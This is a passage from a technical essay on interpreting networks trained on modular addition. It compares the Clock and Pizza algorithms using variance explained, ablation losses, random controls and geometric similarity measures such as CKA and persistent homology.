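| FVE, fixed scale | Yes | Yes | Large errors on a few inputs |
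| R² or correlation | Yes | No | Large errors on a few inputs; wrong overall scale |
| Answer agreement | No | No | Any error that leaves the highest logit in place |
| KL divergence | No | Yes | Errors among very unlikely answers |
| Loss under the formula | No | Yes | Any difference that favours the right answer |

The example with seven numbers shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the network's logits are a single Clock wave, and a program predicts them by giving the right answer 1 and every other answer 0. The network and the program choose the same answer for every input, but the correlation between their logits is only 0.58, R² is one third and the standardised FVE is 0.15.

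None of these averages limits the worst error on a single input, and none describes the shape that the outputs form together.

### The transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied is still the standard example. The Clock formula, with five fitted amplitudes, explained 95 percent of the variance in its logits. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.975, but the typical error was still 22 percent of the logits' standard deviation. After 40,000 passes through its training pairs, the transformer had a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the held-out pairs. When Nanda and colleagues computed the loss from the formula's logits instead, it fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

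Fuentes and colleagues report 96.9 percent for the same network and the same five frequencies, but their test was more lenient. For each of the 113 answers, they fitted ten coefficients, one for the cosine and one for the sine of w_k(a+b) at each frequency, for a total of 1,130 fitted numbers instead of five. Their result shows that the logits depend on a+b through these frequencies. Unlike the five-amplitude fit, it doesn't test whether the waves for answer c peak where a+b equals c.

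Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss each time.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Use the formula's logits | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace 433 neurons with simple expressions in one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a+b at key frequencies in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
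| Keep only ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Replacing the 433 neurons with the simple expressions raised the loss by only 3 percent and left accuracy unchanged, so what the expressions omit has little effect on performance. The output matrix reads the sine and cosine of each key frequency from the ten directions. Removing those directions raised the loss above 4.73 (log 113), the loss from guessing uniformly.

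Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, behaved the same way. Each used three or four key frequencies, and removing these raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Removing everything else lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

### Restricted and excluded loss

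Nanda and colleagues also used two of these deletions to follow the algorithm during training. They computed the restricted loss after keeping only a constant and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies. They computed the excluded loss on the training pairs after deleting the key frequencies and keeping the rest. A network that relies on memorised answers should have a low excluded loss, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies and deleting a few has little effect on them.

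The network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs its training and test losses barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trigonometric algorithm was gradually replacing memorisation well before test accuracy jumped. The jump came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers.

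The excluded loss is better evidence than the restricted loss. Filtering the lookup table described above would lower its restricted loss too, because averaging over pairs with the same sum gives it answers for pairs it never stored. Its excluded loss would hardly change, since deleting five frequencies lowers the right answer's logit by less than 3 percent. A rising excluded loss is therefore hard to explain if the network is only memorising.

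### What a lower loss means

If the formula matched the network exactly, the loss wouldn't change. The fall from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ therefore shows that the two differ, even though the formula gives the lower loss.

The difference is also smaller than a fivefold drop in loss suggests. If an input's wrong answers all have the same logit, the two losses correspond to gaps of 20.0 and 21.6 between the right answer's logit and the others. The loss depends on the exponential of this gap, so a small change in the gap has a large effect on the loss.

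The drop in loss does show that the 5 percent of variation outside the formula was, on balance, making the network's answers worse. This fits the view that the variation is leftover memorisation or noise. That view would be harder to maintain if the loss had risen, because the network would then have been benefiting from something the formula lacks. Sager and colleagues' networks fit the same pattern. The formula alone gave the right answer an average margin of 6.1 to 6.8, compared with about 5 for the full networks on their training pairs.

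However, a program can have a low loss without resembling the network. A program that gives the right answer a logit of 25 and every other answer 0 has a loss of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, far below both figures. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network that gets every training pair right can have any training loss between 0 and log p. Filtering can also improve networks that have learned the task badly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks trained on partly wrong labels whose test accuracy recovered when only their strongest frequencies were kept. The deleted remainder was part of what those networks had learned to do, so an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete even though it performs better.

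### What the formula has to beat

To interpret a share of variance explained, we need to know what a wrong hypothesis would score. The ordinary addition program, which gives every wrong answer the same logit, provides a baseline. When p = 113, this baseline rises by 1/56, or 1.8 percentage points, with each frequency the researcher adds. The table compares it with the results for some of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained. One of these networks was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

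| Network | Key frequencies | Variance explained | Baseline | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, 30% of pairs for training | 5 | 95% | 9% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 70% of pairs for training | 3 | 99.0% | 5% | 9.85 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80% of pairs for training | 2 | 63.9% | 4% | 5.83 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two layers | 3 | 91.8% | 5% | 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two layers, different run | 4 | 91.4% | 7% | 4.18 × 10⁻² |
| Dropout of 20% | 9 | 71.3% | 16% | 0.265 |

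All six networks easily beat the baseline, but the formula explains some better than others. The network with two key frequencies is more than 99.95 percent accurate, yet the formula fails to explain over a third of the variation in its logits. This may be because a third frequency was overlooked. The formula explains almost the same share of variance in each of the two-layer networks, although their losses differ by a factor of more than 40,000.

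Penalizing a formula for each frequency it uses has a drawback, because a network can use trigonometry and still give all the wrong answers equal logits. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a ReLU network that adds up waves at all frequencies, aiming for a logit of p on the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof that certain wide networks use every frequency when their margin is as large as possible. A five-wave formula would fail on such networks. A 56-wave formula would fit them, but we would learn nothing from the fit, so the evidence would have to come from their neurons.

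Memorisation gives a lower baseline than flat logits. For the lookup table holding 30 percent of the pairs, five frequencies explain 0.3 × 5/56, or 2.7 percent. Fuentes and colleagues measured 2.8 percent in the transformer at epoch 2,400, when it had memorised its training pairs but had barely begun to generalise. The agreement may be partly luck, since a real network's logits for unseen pairs aren't zero, but it suggests the rise to 96.9 percent by epoch 40,000 started from about the level of pure memorisation.

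### Random frequencies and shuffled labels

The researcher can check that the chosen frequencies matter by repeating the fit with random ones. The Clock formula doesn't require sampling, because its waves are orthogonal. The share explained by any set of frequencies is therefore the sum of their individual shares, and the average over all sets of five is 5/56 of what all 56 explain together. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, 61 percent of the possible sets contain no key frequency, and none of those sets can explain more than the 5 percent that the key frequencies leave unexplained.

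Accuracy isn't additive in this way, so experiments that delete frequencies do need random draws. Sager and colleagues made 20 draws for each network and each number of frequencies. With standard training, keeping the four strongest of the 15 frequencies gave 57 percent accuracy, while keeping four random ones gave 21 percent. With twelve frequencies kept, accuracy was 100 percent for the strongest and 90 percent for random ones, so the control is most informative when few frequencies remain.

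A further control is to train networks on shuffled labels, where there is no rule to find, and put them through the whole analysis, including the choice of frequencies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how to turn this into a statistical test. If n of N such networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (n + 1)/(N + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 networks. Passing the test shows that the procedure doesn't find the algorithm in every network that fits its training data, but it doesn't rule out the flat-logit program, whose labels are correct.

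Some random candidates can also do much better than the average one. Lžičař compiled known programs into transformers, so he knew which internal directions each program used. He compared these with 500 random pairs of directions, measuring how much of the network's response to an ablation each candidate failed to predict on held-out inputs. The correct directions left essentially no error. The median random pair left about 60 percent, but the best left only 1 to 6 percent, depending on the computation. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct pair. A proposed formula should therefore beat the best random candidate, not just the typical one.

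The part of the logits that the formula fails to explain needs a separate check. If it is noise, it should differ between networks trained from different starting weights. Sager and colleagues found a correlation of 0.235 between the unexplained parts and considered this little evidence of a second shared computation. But that correlation is well above zero for arrays of 29,791 numbers. Their networks shared the same training pairs, so similar memorised answers could account for it. Comparing the unexplained parts on held-out pairs alone would help show whether they do.

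## Testing the formula against a rival: Clock and Pizza

The Pizza algorithm is harder to rule out than a program that scores all wrong answers equally. It is also trigonometric, places numbers on the same circles as the Clock algorithm, and produces waves in a+b−c. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found and named it in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which studied transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Its logits are similar enough to the Clock formula's that a researcher who fits only one of the two formulas can get a high score with the wrong one.

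### Adding numbers by averaging

The Clock algorithm multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this, because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply the values that it moves. The Pizza algorithm avoids multiplication by starting from the average of the two embeddings. With w = 2πk/p, the midpoint of the straight line between the points for a and b is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

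The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle at the angle w(a+b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on the same line, on one side of the centre or the other. The lines for different sums divide the disc into thin slices, like a pizza.

To find the answer, the network has to treat the two halves of each line alike and double the angle. It can do both with absolute values. For any number u, it can project the midpoint onto the direction wu/2 and onto the perpendicular direction, take the absolute value of each projection, and subtract the perpendicular one from the other. This gives

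|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (|cos t| − |sin t|), where t = w(a+b−u)/2

The expression in brackets is close to cos(2t). The two differ by up to 0.17 at some angles, but a cosine wave accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the expression. The result is therefore roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−u)). Setting wu to zero and then to a quarter turn yields the cosine and sine of w(a+b), both multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The output matrix combines them as in the Clock algorithm, which leads to the Pizza formula:

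predicted logit of c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

A hidden layer of ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Trained networks use more projections than this minimal version. Zhong and colleagues examined one network weight by weight and found that 44 neurons were used for a single circle, and that their combined output was close to a cosine of the doubled angle.

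The extra factor doesn't depend on how many projections a network uses. If the hidden layer receives only the sum of two points on a circle, each neuron's input is a multiple of cos(w(a−b)/2). The output of a ReLU neuron without a bias term is then proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and so are the logits. For this reason, Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by the pattern in the logits rather than by a particular circuit.

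In the example with seven numbers, four unordered pairs of inputs add up to 2 modulo 7. For k = 1, the Clock formula gives the right answer a logit of 1 and a margin of 0.377 for all four pairs. In the Pizza formula, the factor makes both values depend on how far apart the inputs are.

| Inputs | Difference | Pizza logit of the right answer | Pizza margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.377 |
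| 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.901 | 0.339 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.623 | 0.235 |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 0.223 | 0.084 |

The Pizza algorithm fails completely when the inputs are opposite. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums of 8, 10 and 12. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. For p = 59, the factor falls to 0.027 for the most nearly opposite pairs, so even a little noise can change the answer. Different frequencies have different near-opposite pairs, so a Pizza network benefits considerably from using several.

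### Zhong and colleagues' tests

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with ReLU neurons, each trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model A has constant attention, so it mixes the two embeddings in fixed proportions. Model B has ordinary, learned attention.

"The Clock and the Pizza" reduced each network's embedding to one circle at a time by keeping only two of its principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most). With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a−b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4 percent. Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a−b, and it reached 100 percent with three circles.

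They then compared all 205,379 logits of Model A with both formulas, again keeping one circle at a time.

| Frequency of the circle | Variance explained by Clock | Variance explained by Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

Pizza clearly describes these circles better. But if Zhong and colleagues had tried only the Clock formula, they might have taken its 75 percent for a reasonable match with some noise.

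"The Clock and the Pizza" also introduces two measures that don't require fitting either formula. The first, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine of the angle between a logit's gradient with respect to the embedding of a and its gradient with respect to the embedding of b. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the two gradients are identical and the score is 1. In the Clock algorithm, differentiating the product formula gives gradients separated by the angle w(a−b), whose cosine averages to zero over all pairs.

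Distance irrelevance uses only the right answer's logits. It is the standard deviation of these logits among pairs with the same a−b, averaged over all values of a−b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. Exact Pizza logits score 0, because the right answer's logit depends only on a−b. The measure is undefined for exact Clock logits, because the right answer has the same logit for every pair, which makes both standard deviations zero.

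| Measure | Exact Pizza | Model A | Model B | Exact Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.9937 | 0.3336 | 0 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | Undefined |

Model A is close to an exact Pizza on both measures, but Model B is further from an exact Clock. Its gradients are about a third of the way towards symmetry, and its distance irrelevance of 0.85 means that a−b could account for up to 28 percent of the variance in the right answer's logits. When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence of Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock.

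The boundary between the types is somewhat arbitrary. In the first version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues separated typical Pizza networks from typical Clock networks at a distance irrelevance of 0.5. The final version gives 0.4, but they used 0.6 in their experiments on networks between the two types. In those experiments, they mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. Networks changed from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share. However, the architecture doesn't determine the type. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues found a network of width 1,024 with fully learned attention that had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, both typical of Pizza.

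In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) calculated both measures for more networks, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100. Networks with constant and learned attention overlapped on both measures, though gradient symmetricity separated them better. The researchers used different training settings from the earlier study, which may explain part of the overlap, but they argue that the two kinds of network share one geometry.

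They also tested networks without attention. Those that add the two embeddings before the hidden layer scored like Pizza, while those that place the embeddings side by side scored at the opposite extreme, with low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the measures detect whether each neuron's waves for a and b have the same phase. When the phases are separate, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| averages out to a constant over many neurons, as in Swaroop's calculation, which leaves the Clock formula. A Clock-like score is therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies its inputs in the attention layer, because networks without attention can get one too.

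### Why the Clock formula explains 81 percent of Pizza logits

We can calculate the Clock formula's score on logits that follow the Pizza formula exactly. Let θ = w(a−b), the angle between the two inputs on the circle. Both formulas multiply the same wave, cos(w(a+b−c)), by a number that doesn't depend on c. This multiplier is 1 for Clock and |cos(θ/2)| for Pizza. Fitting the Clock formula to Pizza logits therefore replaces a multiplier that varies between 0 and 1 with one constant amplitude.

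The best amplitude is the average of |cos(θ/2)|, which is 2/π, or about 0.64. The share of variance explained is the square of this average divided by the average of the squared multiplier. Since cos²(θ/2) averages 1/2,

R² = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

The calculation is the same in the other direction, so the Pizza formula also explains 81 percent of exact Clock logits. Sager and colleagues found 0.81 both ways when they fitted each formula to synthetic logits made from the other. Adding more frequencies doesn't help tell the formulas apart, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over c and the same 81 percent applies to each one.

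Zhong and colleagues calculated the figures in their table from standardised logits, with no fitted amplitude. By that measure, the Clock formula would score 80 percent on logits that followed the Pizza formula exactly. It scored only 75 percent on Model A's circles, so the logits of those circles depend on a−b slightly more strongly than the Pizza formula predicts.

The Clock formula fits a pure Pizza network with an R² of 0.81. That is high enough to mislead, because many of the trained networks discussed so far fit the formulas proposed for them less well. The 95 percent that Nanda and colleagues measured is too high for pure Pizza logits, but it doesn't rule out every algorithm that starts by averaging the embeddings, because a network that starts this way can correct its logits.

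### A Pizza network with Clock logits

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied a transformer with constant attention, again trained on addition modulo 59. It has 512 hidden neurons and four key frequencies. They fitted both formulas to its logits. The Clock formula fitted better, although the transformer has essentially the same architecture as Model A and so should have followed the Pizza formula.

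They then used the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2 to split each neuron's output into two parts, and fitted the formulas to the part of the logits that comes from the absolute values.

| Logits | R² of the Clock formula | R² of the Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Absolute-value part only | 0.85 | 0.99 |

So the absolute-value part behaves like a Pizza, as expected, and the linear part, x/2, makes the total look like a Clock. The linear part adds little to the logits, and in the simplest version of the algorithm it would add nothing.

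To see why, consider a neuron with frequency k and phase φ. Its input is cos(θ/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues found that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and that the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral over φ, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle. (They also prove bounds on the error of this approximation.) For the absolute values, the integral over a full turn is

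∫ |cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) · cos(w(a+b−c))

Multiplying this by |cos(θ/2)| gives the Pizza formula. Without the absolute value, the integral is zero, because one wave completes one cycle while the other completes two, so their product averages to zero.

However, the neurons' inputs also contain a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. It comes from a second circle in the embedding, on which each number's angle is 2w times the number. Averaging two points on that circle produces a factor of cos(w(a−b)), by the same identity as before. The phase of this wave is about 2φ plus half a turn, and the half turn reverses its sign. The wave now completes two cycles as φ goes around once, just like the output weights, so the integral no longer vanishes:

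∫ −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = −π · cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

The network's logits therefore include a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). This term raises the right answer's logit when the inputs are nearly opposite, where cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1 and the Pizza algorithm is weakest. When the inputs are equal, the term lowers the right answer's logit, which is already high.

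This pattern appeared in more than one network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, and in about 84 percent of neurons, the second-strongest wave in the input had twice the main frequency.

Zhong and colleagues had already seen these second circles in Model A and called them accompanying pizzas. Their formula for the circles' output expands to the same −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), and it explained over 97 percent of the variance in the logits when they isolated one of the circles. But deleting the circles from the trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 percent, so they concluded that the circles play no significant role in the final predictions. That conclusion is reasonable for which answer the network gives, but Yip and colleagues' results suggest that the second circles can determine which formula its logits follow.

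The second circles also help reconcile the two papers' results. Isolating one main circle, as Zhong and colleagues did for their comparison, removes the second circle that corrects it. This leaves an almost pure Pizza, even if the complete network's logits are closer to the Clock formula.

### How a small correction changes the best formula

It may seem surprising that a weak second wave can raise the Clock formula's R² from 0.81 to 0.98. The Fourier series of the Pizza multiplier explains it:

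|cos(θ/2)| = (2/π) · (1 + (2/3)cos θ − (2/15)cos 2θ + (2/35)cos 3θ − …)

The constant is the part that the Clock formula can match, and the rest is what it misses. Almost all of the rest is in the cos θ term. Of the average squared multiplier, which is 0.5, the constant contributes 0.405, the cos θ term 0.090 and all later terms together only 0.005. The correction in Yip and colleagues' network is a negative multiple of cos θ, so it can cancel the largest mismatch. If the cancellation is exact, the Clock formula's R² becomes

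0.405 / (0.405 + 0.005) ≈ 0.99

Exact cancellation needs a correction with an amplitude of 4/(3π), or about 0.42, relative to the Pizza wave. The next table shows how this correction changes the right answer's logit.

| Angle between the inputs | Pizza multiplier | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.42 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 180° | 0 | +0.42 | 0.42 |

The total stays between 0.42 and 0.72. The Clock formula, with its best amplitude of 0.64, approximates it well.

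If the correction removes nine tenths of the cos θ term, the Clock formula should explain 99 percent of the variance and the Pizza formula 85 percent. The measured values for the whole network are 98 and 86 percent. This agreement is about as close as one could expect, since the network has four frequencies whose corrections may differ in strength.

The Clock formula describes this network's logits well, scoring 0.98 compared with 0.95 for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, but the network doesn't follow the steps of the Clock algorithm. Its constant attention can't multiply one input by the other, and its hidden layer works by averaging, taking absolute values and adding a correction.

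### Comparing rivals in practice

A researcher should fit both formulas to the same logits, separately and together, and report all the scores. Sager and colleagues did this for their networks. The Clock waves explained only about half of the variance, so that score alone could not exclude Pizza. Adding Pizza waves to the fit raised R² by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for synthetic Pizza logits and 0.001 for noise, which rules out a plain Pizza.

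A corrected Pizza would be harder to detect this way. If the correction cancels the cos θ term exactly, adding Pizza waves to the Clock fit improves it by only about 0.0006, because the correction removes the difference that the combined fit detects. To cover this case, the researcher can add cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)) waves as a third candidate, or check directly how the logits depend on a−b.

The formulas differ most on nearly opposite pairs, where the Clock formula predicts logits as large as for any other pair and the Pizza formula predicts logits close to zero. Averaging over all pairs dilutes this difference, so it is better to estimate each wave's amplitude separately for every input, as in the check for memorised answers, and plot it against a−b. The plot should be flat for a Clock and follow |cos(θ/2)| for a Pizza. For a fully corrected Pizza, it should stay between 0.42 and 0.72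 of the Pizza wave's amplitude.

Distance irrelevance reduces this plot to a single number, which loses information. Suppose a network's multiplier is 1 + 0.1·cos θ. The Clock formula explains 99.5 percent of the variance in the network's logits, but the network's distance irrelevance is 0, the score of an exact Pizza, because the variation in the right answer's logit, though small, depends entirely on a−b. A network could therefore count as Pizza by Zhong and colleagues' measure and still fit the Clock formula better, as constant-attention networks may.

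In Sager and colleagues' networks, distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. With 31 pairs for each value of a−b, random variation unrelated to a−b would score about 0.98, so these scores show no dependence on a−b. This rules out Pizza, but it doesn't show how the networks arrive at the Clock formula, because networks that receive the two inputs side by side, as these do, can produce Clock logits by giving each input its own phase.

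Fitting the parts of a network separately can reveal things that fitting the total does not, as it did for both single circles and absolute values. But the choice of parts matters. A ReLU neuron never computes x/2 and |x|/2 separately, so the 0.99 for the absolute-value part describes a quantity that exists only in the researcher's analysis. Deleting the second circles from the embedding would be a more direct test. If the account is right, the whole network's logits should then move closer to the Pizza formula, and the Clock formula's R² should fall to about 0.81.

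Even if a formula beats one rival, the network could be using a third algorithm. Among the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy, only 34 percent had embeddings that met their strict criterion for being circular. The others included networks whose embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work.

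## Comparing the geometry of predicted and actual outputs

The p logits for each input can be treated as the coordinates of a point in p-dimensional space, so all p² inputs together form a cloud of points. A proposed algorithm predicts the shape of this cloud as well as its individual coordinates. Researchers can also compare shapes in hidden layers, where the algorithm rarely predicts each neuron's value. But the shapes can match perfectly even when all the network's answers are wrong, so a geometric comparison can supplement R² and answer agreement but can't replace them.

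### The shapes that Clock and Pizza predict

For a Clock with one frequency, every point is a mixture of two fixed lists of p numbers, cos(wc) and sin(wc). The input decides only the proportions, which are cos(ws) and sin(ws), with s = a+b. The two lists are perpendicular and both have length √(p/2), so the points lie on a circle with that radius. The inner product of two points, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, is

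(p/2) · cos(w(s−s′))

and their squared distance is p·(1 − cos(w(s−s′))). Inputs with the same sum share a point. In the example with seven numbers, the 49 inputs land on seven evenly spaced points around a circle of radius 1.87.

With several frequencies, the inner product becomes (p/2)·Σ_k α_k²·cos(w_k(s−s′)). Each frequency adds a circle in its own two dimensions. As s increases, the point moves around all the circles at once, at different speeds, and traces a closed curve in twice as many dimensions as there are frequencies. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has five key frequencies, so its curve is in ten dimensions. Its output matrix also reads ten directions from the hidden layer.

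If a network used all frequencies with equal strength, the outputs for any two different sums would be the same distance apart. The cloud would then be a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle, with p − 1 dimensions. The flat program, which scores all wrong answers equally, has this shape too. Many classifiers approach it during training, a tendency known as neural collapse, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that modular addition is an exception. Studies have repeatedly found embeddings and output weights arranged on two-dimensional circles, and the output weights usually become organised first. For p = 113, the outputs of a five-frequency Clock span 10 dimensions and those of the flat program span 112, so counting dimensions is enough to distinguish them.

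The Pizza formula places each point in the same direction from the centre as the Clock formula does, but multiplies its distance by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Each point on the Clock's circle therefore spreads into a spoke. With p = 7, every spoke has points at 1, 0.901, 0.623 and 0.223 of the full radius, for 28 distinct points in total. With p = 59, every spoke has points at 30 distances, the smallest 0.027, so the points fill a disc almost to its centre. A Pizza network with the full correction from a second circle has a multiplier between 0.42 and 0.72, so its points form a ring.

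### Measures of geometric agreement

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions in which the points vary most, and the share of the variance along each. In both a one-frequency Clock and a one-frequency Pizza, the variance is split equally between two directions, so the shares can't distinguish them, but a plot of the points along those directions can.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of points within each cloud and correlates the two rankings. For p = 59, the 3,481 inputs give about six million distances per cloud. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that RSA counts two clouds as similar if sorting their pairs of points by distance gives the same order. Rotating or rescaling a cloud doesn't change the score, and neither does stretching its distances unevenly, as long as their order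 stays the same.

The choice of distance also matters. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, explains that any change that preserves the table of similarities also preserves the score. One common choice, correlation distance, is one minus the correlation between two points' coordinates. It doesn't depend on how far a point lies from the centre, which is the only difference between Clock and Pizza when there is one frequency. RSA with correlation distance would therefore give the two formulas a perfect score of 1, so a researcher needs ordinary Euclidean distance to tell them apart.

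Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares inner products instead of ranked distances. The researcher subtracts the average point from each cloud and computes the inner products of all pairs of points, which gives a table K for one cloud and L for the other. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the tables. The cosine is 1 if the clouds are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

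For two sets of Clock waves with amplitudes α_k and β_k, CKA reduces to Σα_k²β_k² / √(Σα_k⁴ · Σβ_k⁴). Because of the fourth powers, weak waves have little effect on CKA. Suppose a network has one wave of amplitude 1 and another of amplitude 0.5, and the proposed formula contains only the first. The proposed formula explains 80 percent of the variance, but the CKA is 0.97. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that CKA is sensitive to unequal scaling of features, so two networks with the same features at different strengths may not have a high CKA.

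Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that brings one point cloud closest to the other, then measures the remaining mismatch. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) first scales both clouds to the same total size and gives a perfect fit a score of 1.

Persistent homology describes a point cloud by its holes. It joins every pair of points closer than a threshold and fills in each triangle whose corners are all joined. It then gradually raises the threshold and records when holes appear and close. A hole that persists over a wide range of thresholds is probably a feature of the shape, while a short-lived one is probably noise. The Betti number β₀ counts separate pieces, β₁ counts loops and β₂ counts enclosed cavities. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, (1, 2, 1). Betti numbers don't depend on distances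 or angles, or on which input produced which point.

### Three misleading scores

A network that computes a+b+1 instead of a+b has logits cos(w(a+b+1−c)), which are the Clock logits with every answer shifted by one place. This shift only relabels the coordinates, so it doesn't change any distance or inner product between inputs. RSA, CKA and Procrustes alignment therefore all give a perfect score, and the Betti numbers agree, even though the network never gives the right answer. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA depend only on the inner products within each cloud. This is usually an advantage in a hidden layer, where the axes have no fixed meaning, but it is a drawback when comparing logits because each axis corresponds to a specific answer.

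R² can also miss an error that moves every answer by one place. If the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer had equal strength, this shift would give a correlation of −0.39 between the two sets of logits, which is plainly a mismatch. But with p = 59 and only frequency 1, the shift barely changes the logits. R² would be 0.99 even though every answer would be wrong, so the researcher has to check answer agreement separately.

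In the second case, one Clock network uses frequency 1 and another uses frequency 2. Both have p evenly spaced points on a circle, and their PCA plots are identical without labels. Their CKA is 0 because the inputs occur in a different order around the circle. With p = 7, the neighbours of sum 0 are 1 and 6 for frequency 1, and 3 and 4 for frequency 2. If the researcher multiplies every number by the frequency's inverse modulo p, the order becomes the same and the CKA rises to 1. This relabelling is reasonable for asking whether two networks use the same kind of mechanism, but it would defeat the purpose of testing whether a network uses the frequencies that the formula specifies.

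Clock and Pizza logits have a CKA of about 0.81, the same as their R², even though the Clock logits form a circle and the Pizza logits form a disc. Adding frequencies doesn't change this value, as long as both formulas use the same amplitudes.

| Clouds compared | RSA, correlation distance | CKA | Procrustes R² | Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a+b and a+b+1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Same |
| Clock, frequencies 1 and 2 | About 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
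| Clock and Pizza, one frequency | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Different |

### Discs and tori in the first layer

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used geometry and topology to argue that Clock and Pizza networks are the same kind of network. Their evidence comes from transformers with constant and learned attention, and from networks without attention that either add or concatenate the two embeddings, all trained on addition modulo 59.

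They sorted the neurons of the first hidden layer by their strongest frequency and treated each group as a unit. The inputs to a group's ReLU functions form a cloud with one point for each pair (a, b) and one dimension for each neuron. Following earlier fits to trained networks, they assumed that the input to each neuron has the form

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

where the phases φ_L and φ_R vary between neurons. Expanding the first cosine gives cos(wa)·cos φ_L − sin(wa)·sin φ_L, and the second expands in the same way. Whatever the number of neurons, each point therefore depends on only four quantities:

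(cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb))

These are the coordinates of two independent circles, which together form a torus. If φ_L = φ_R in every neuron, the waves for a and b always have the same weights, so only their sums matter:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

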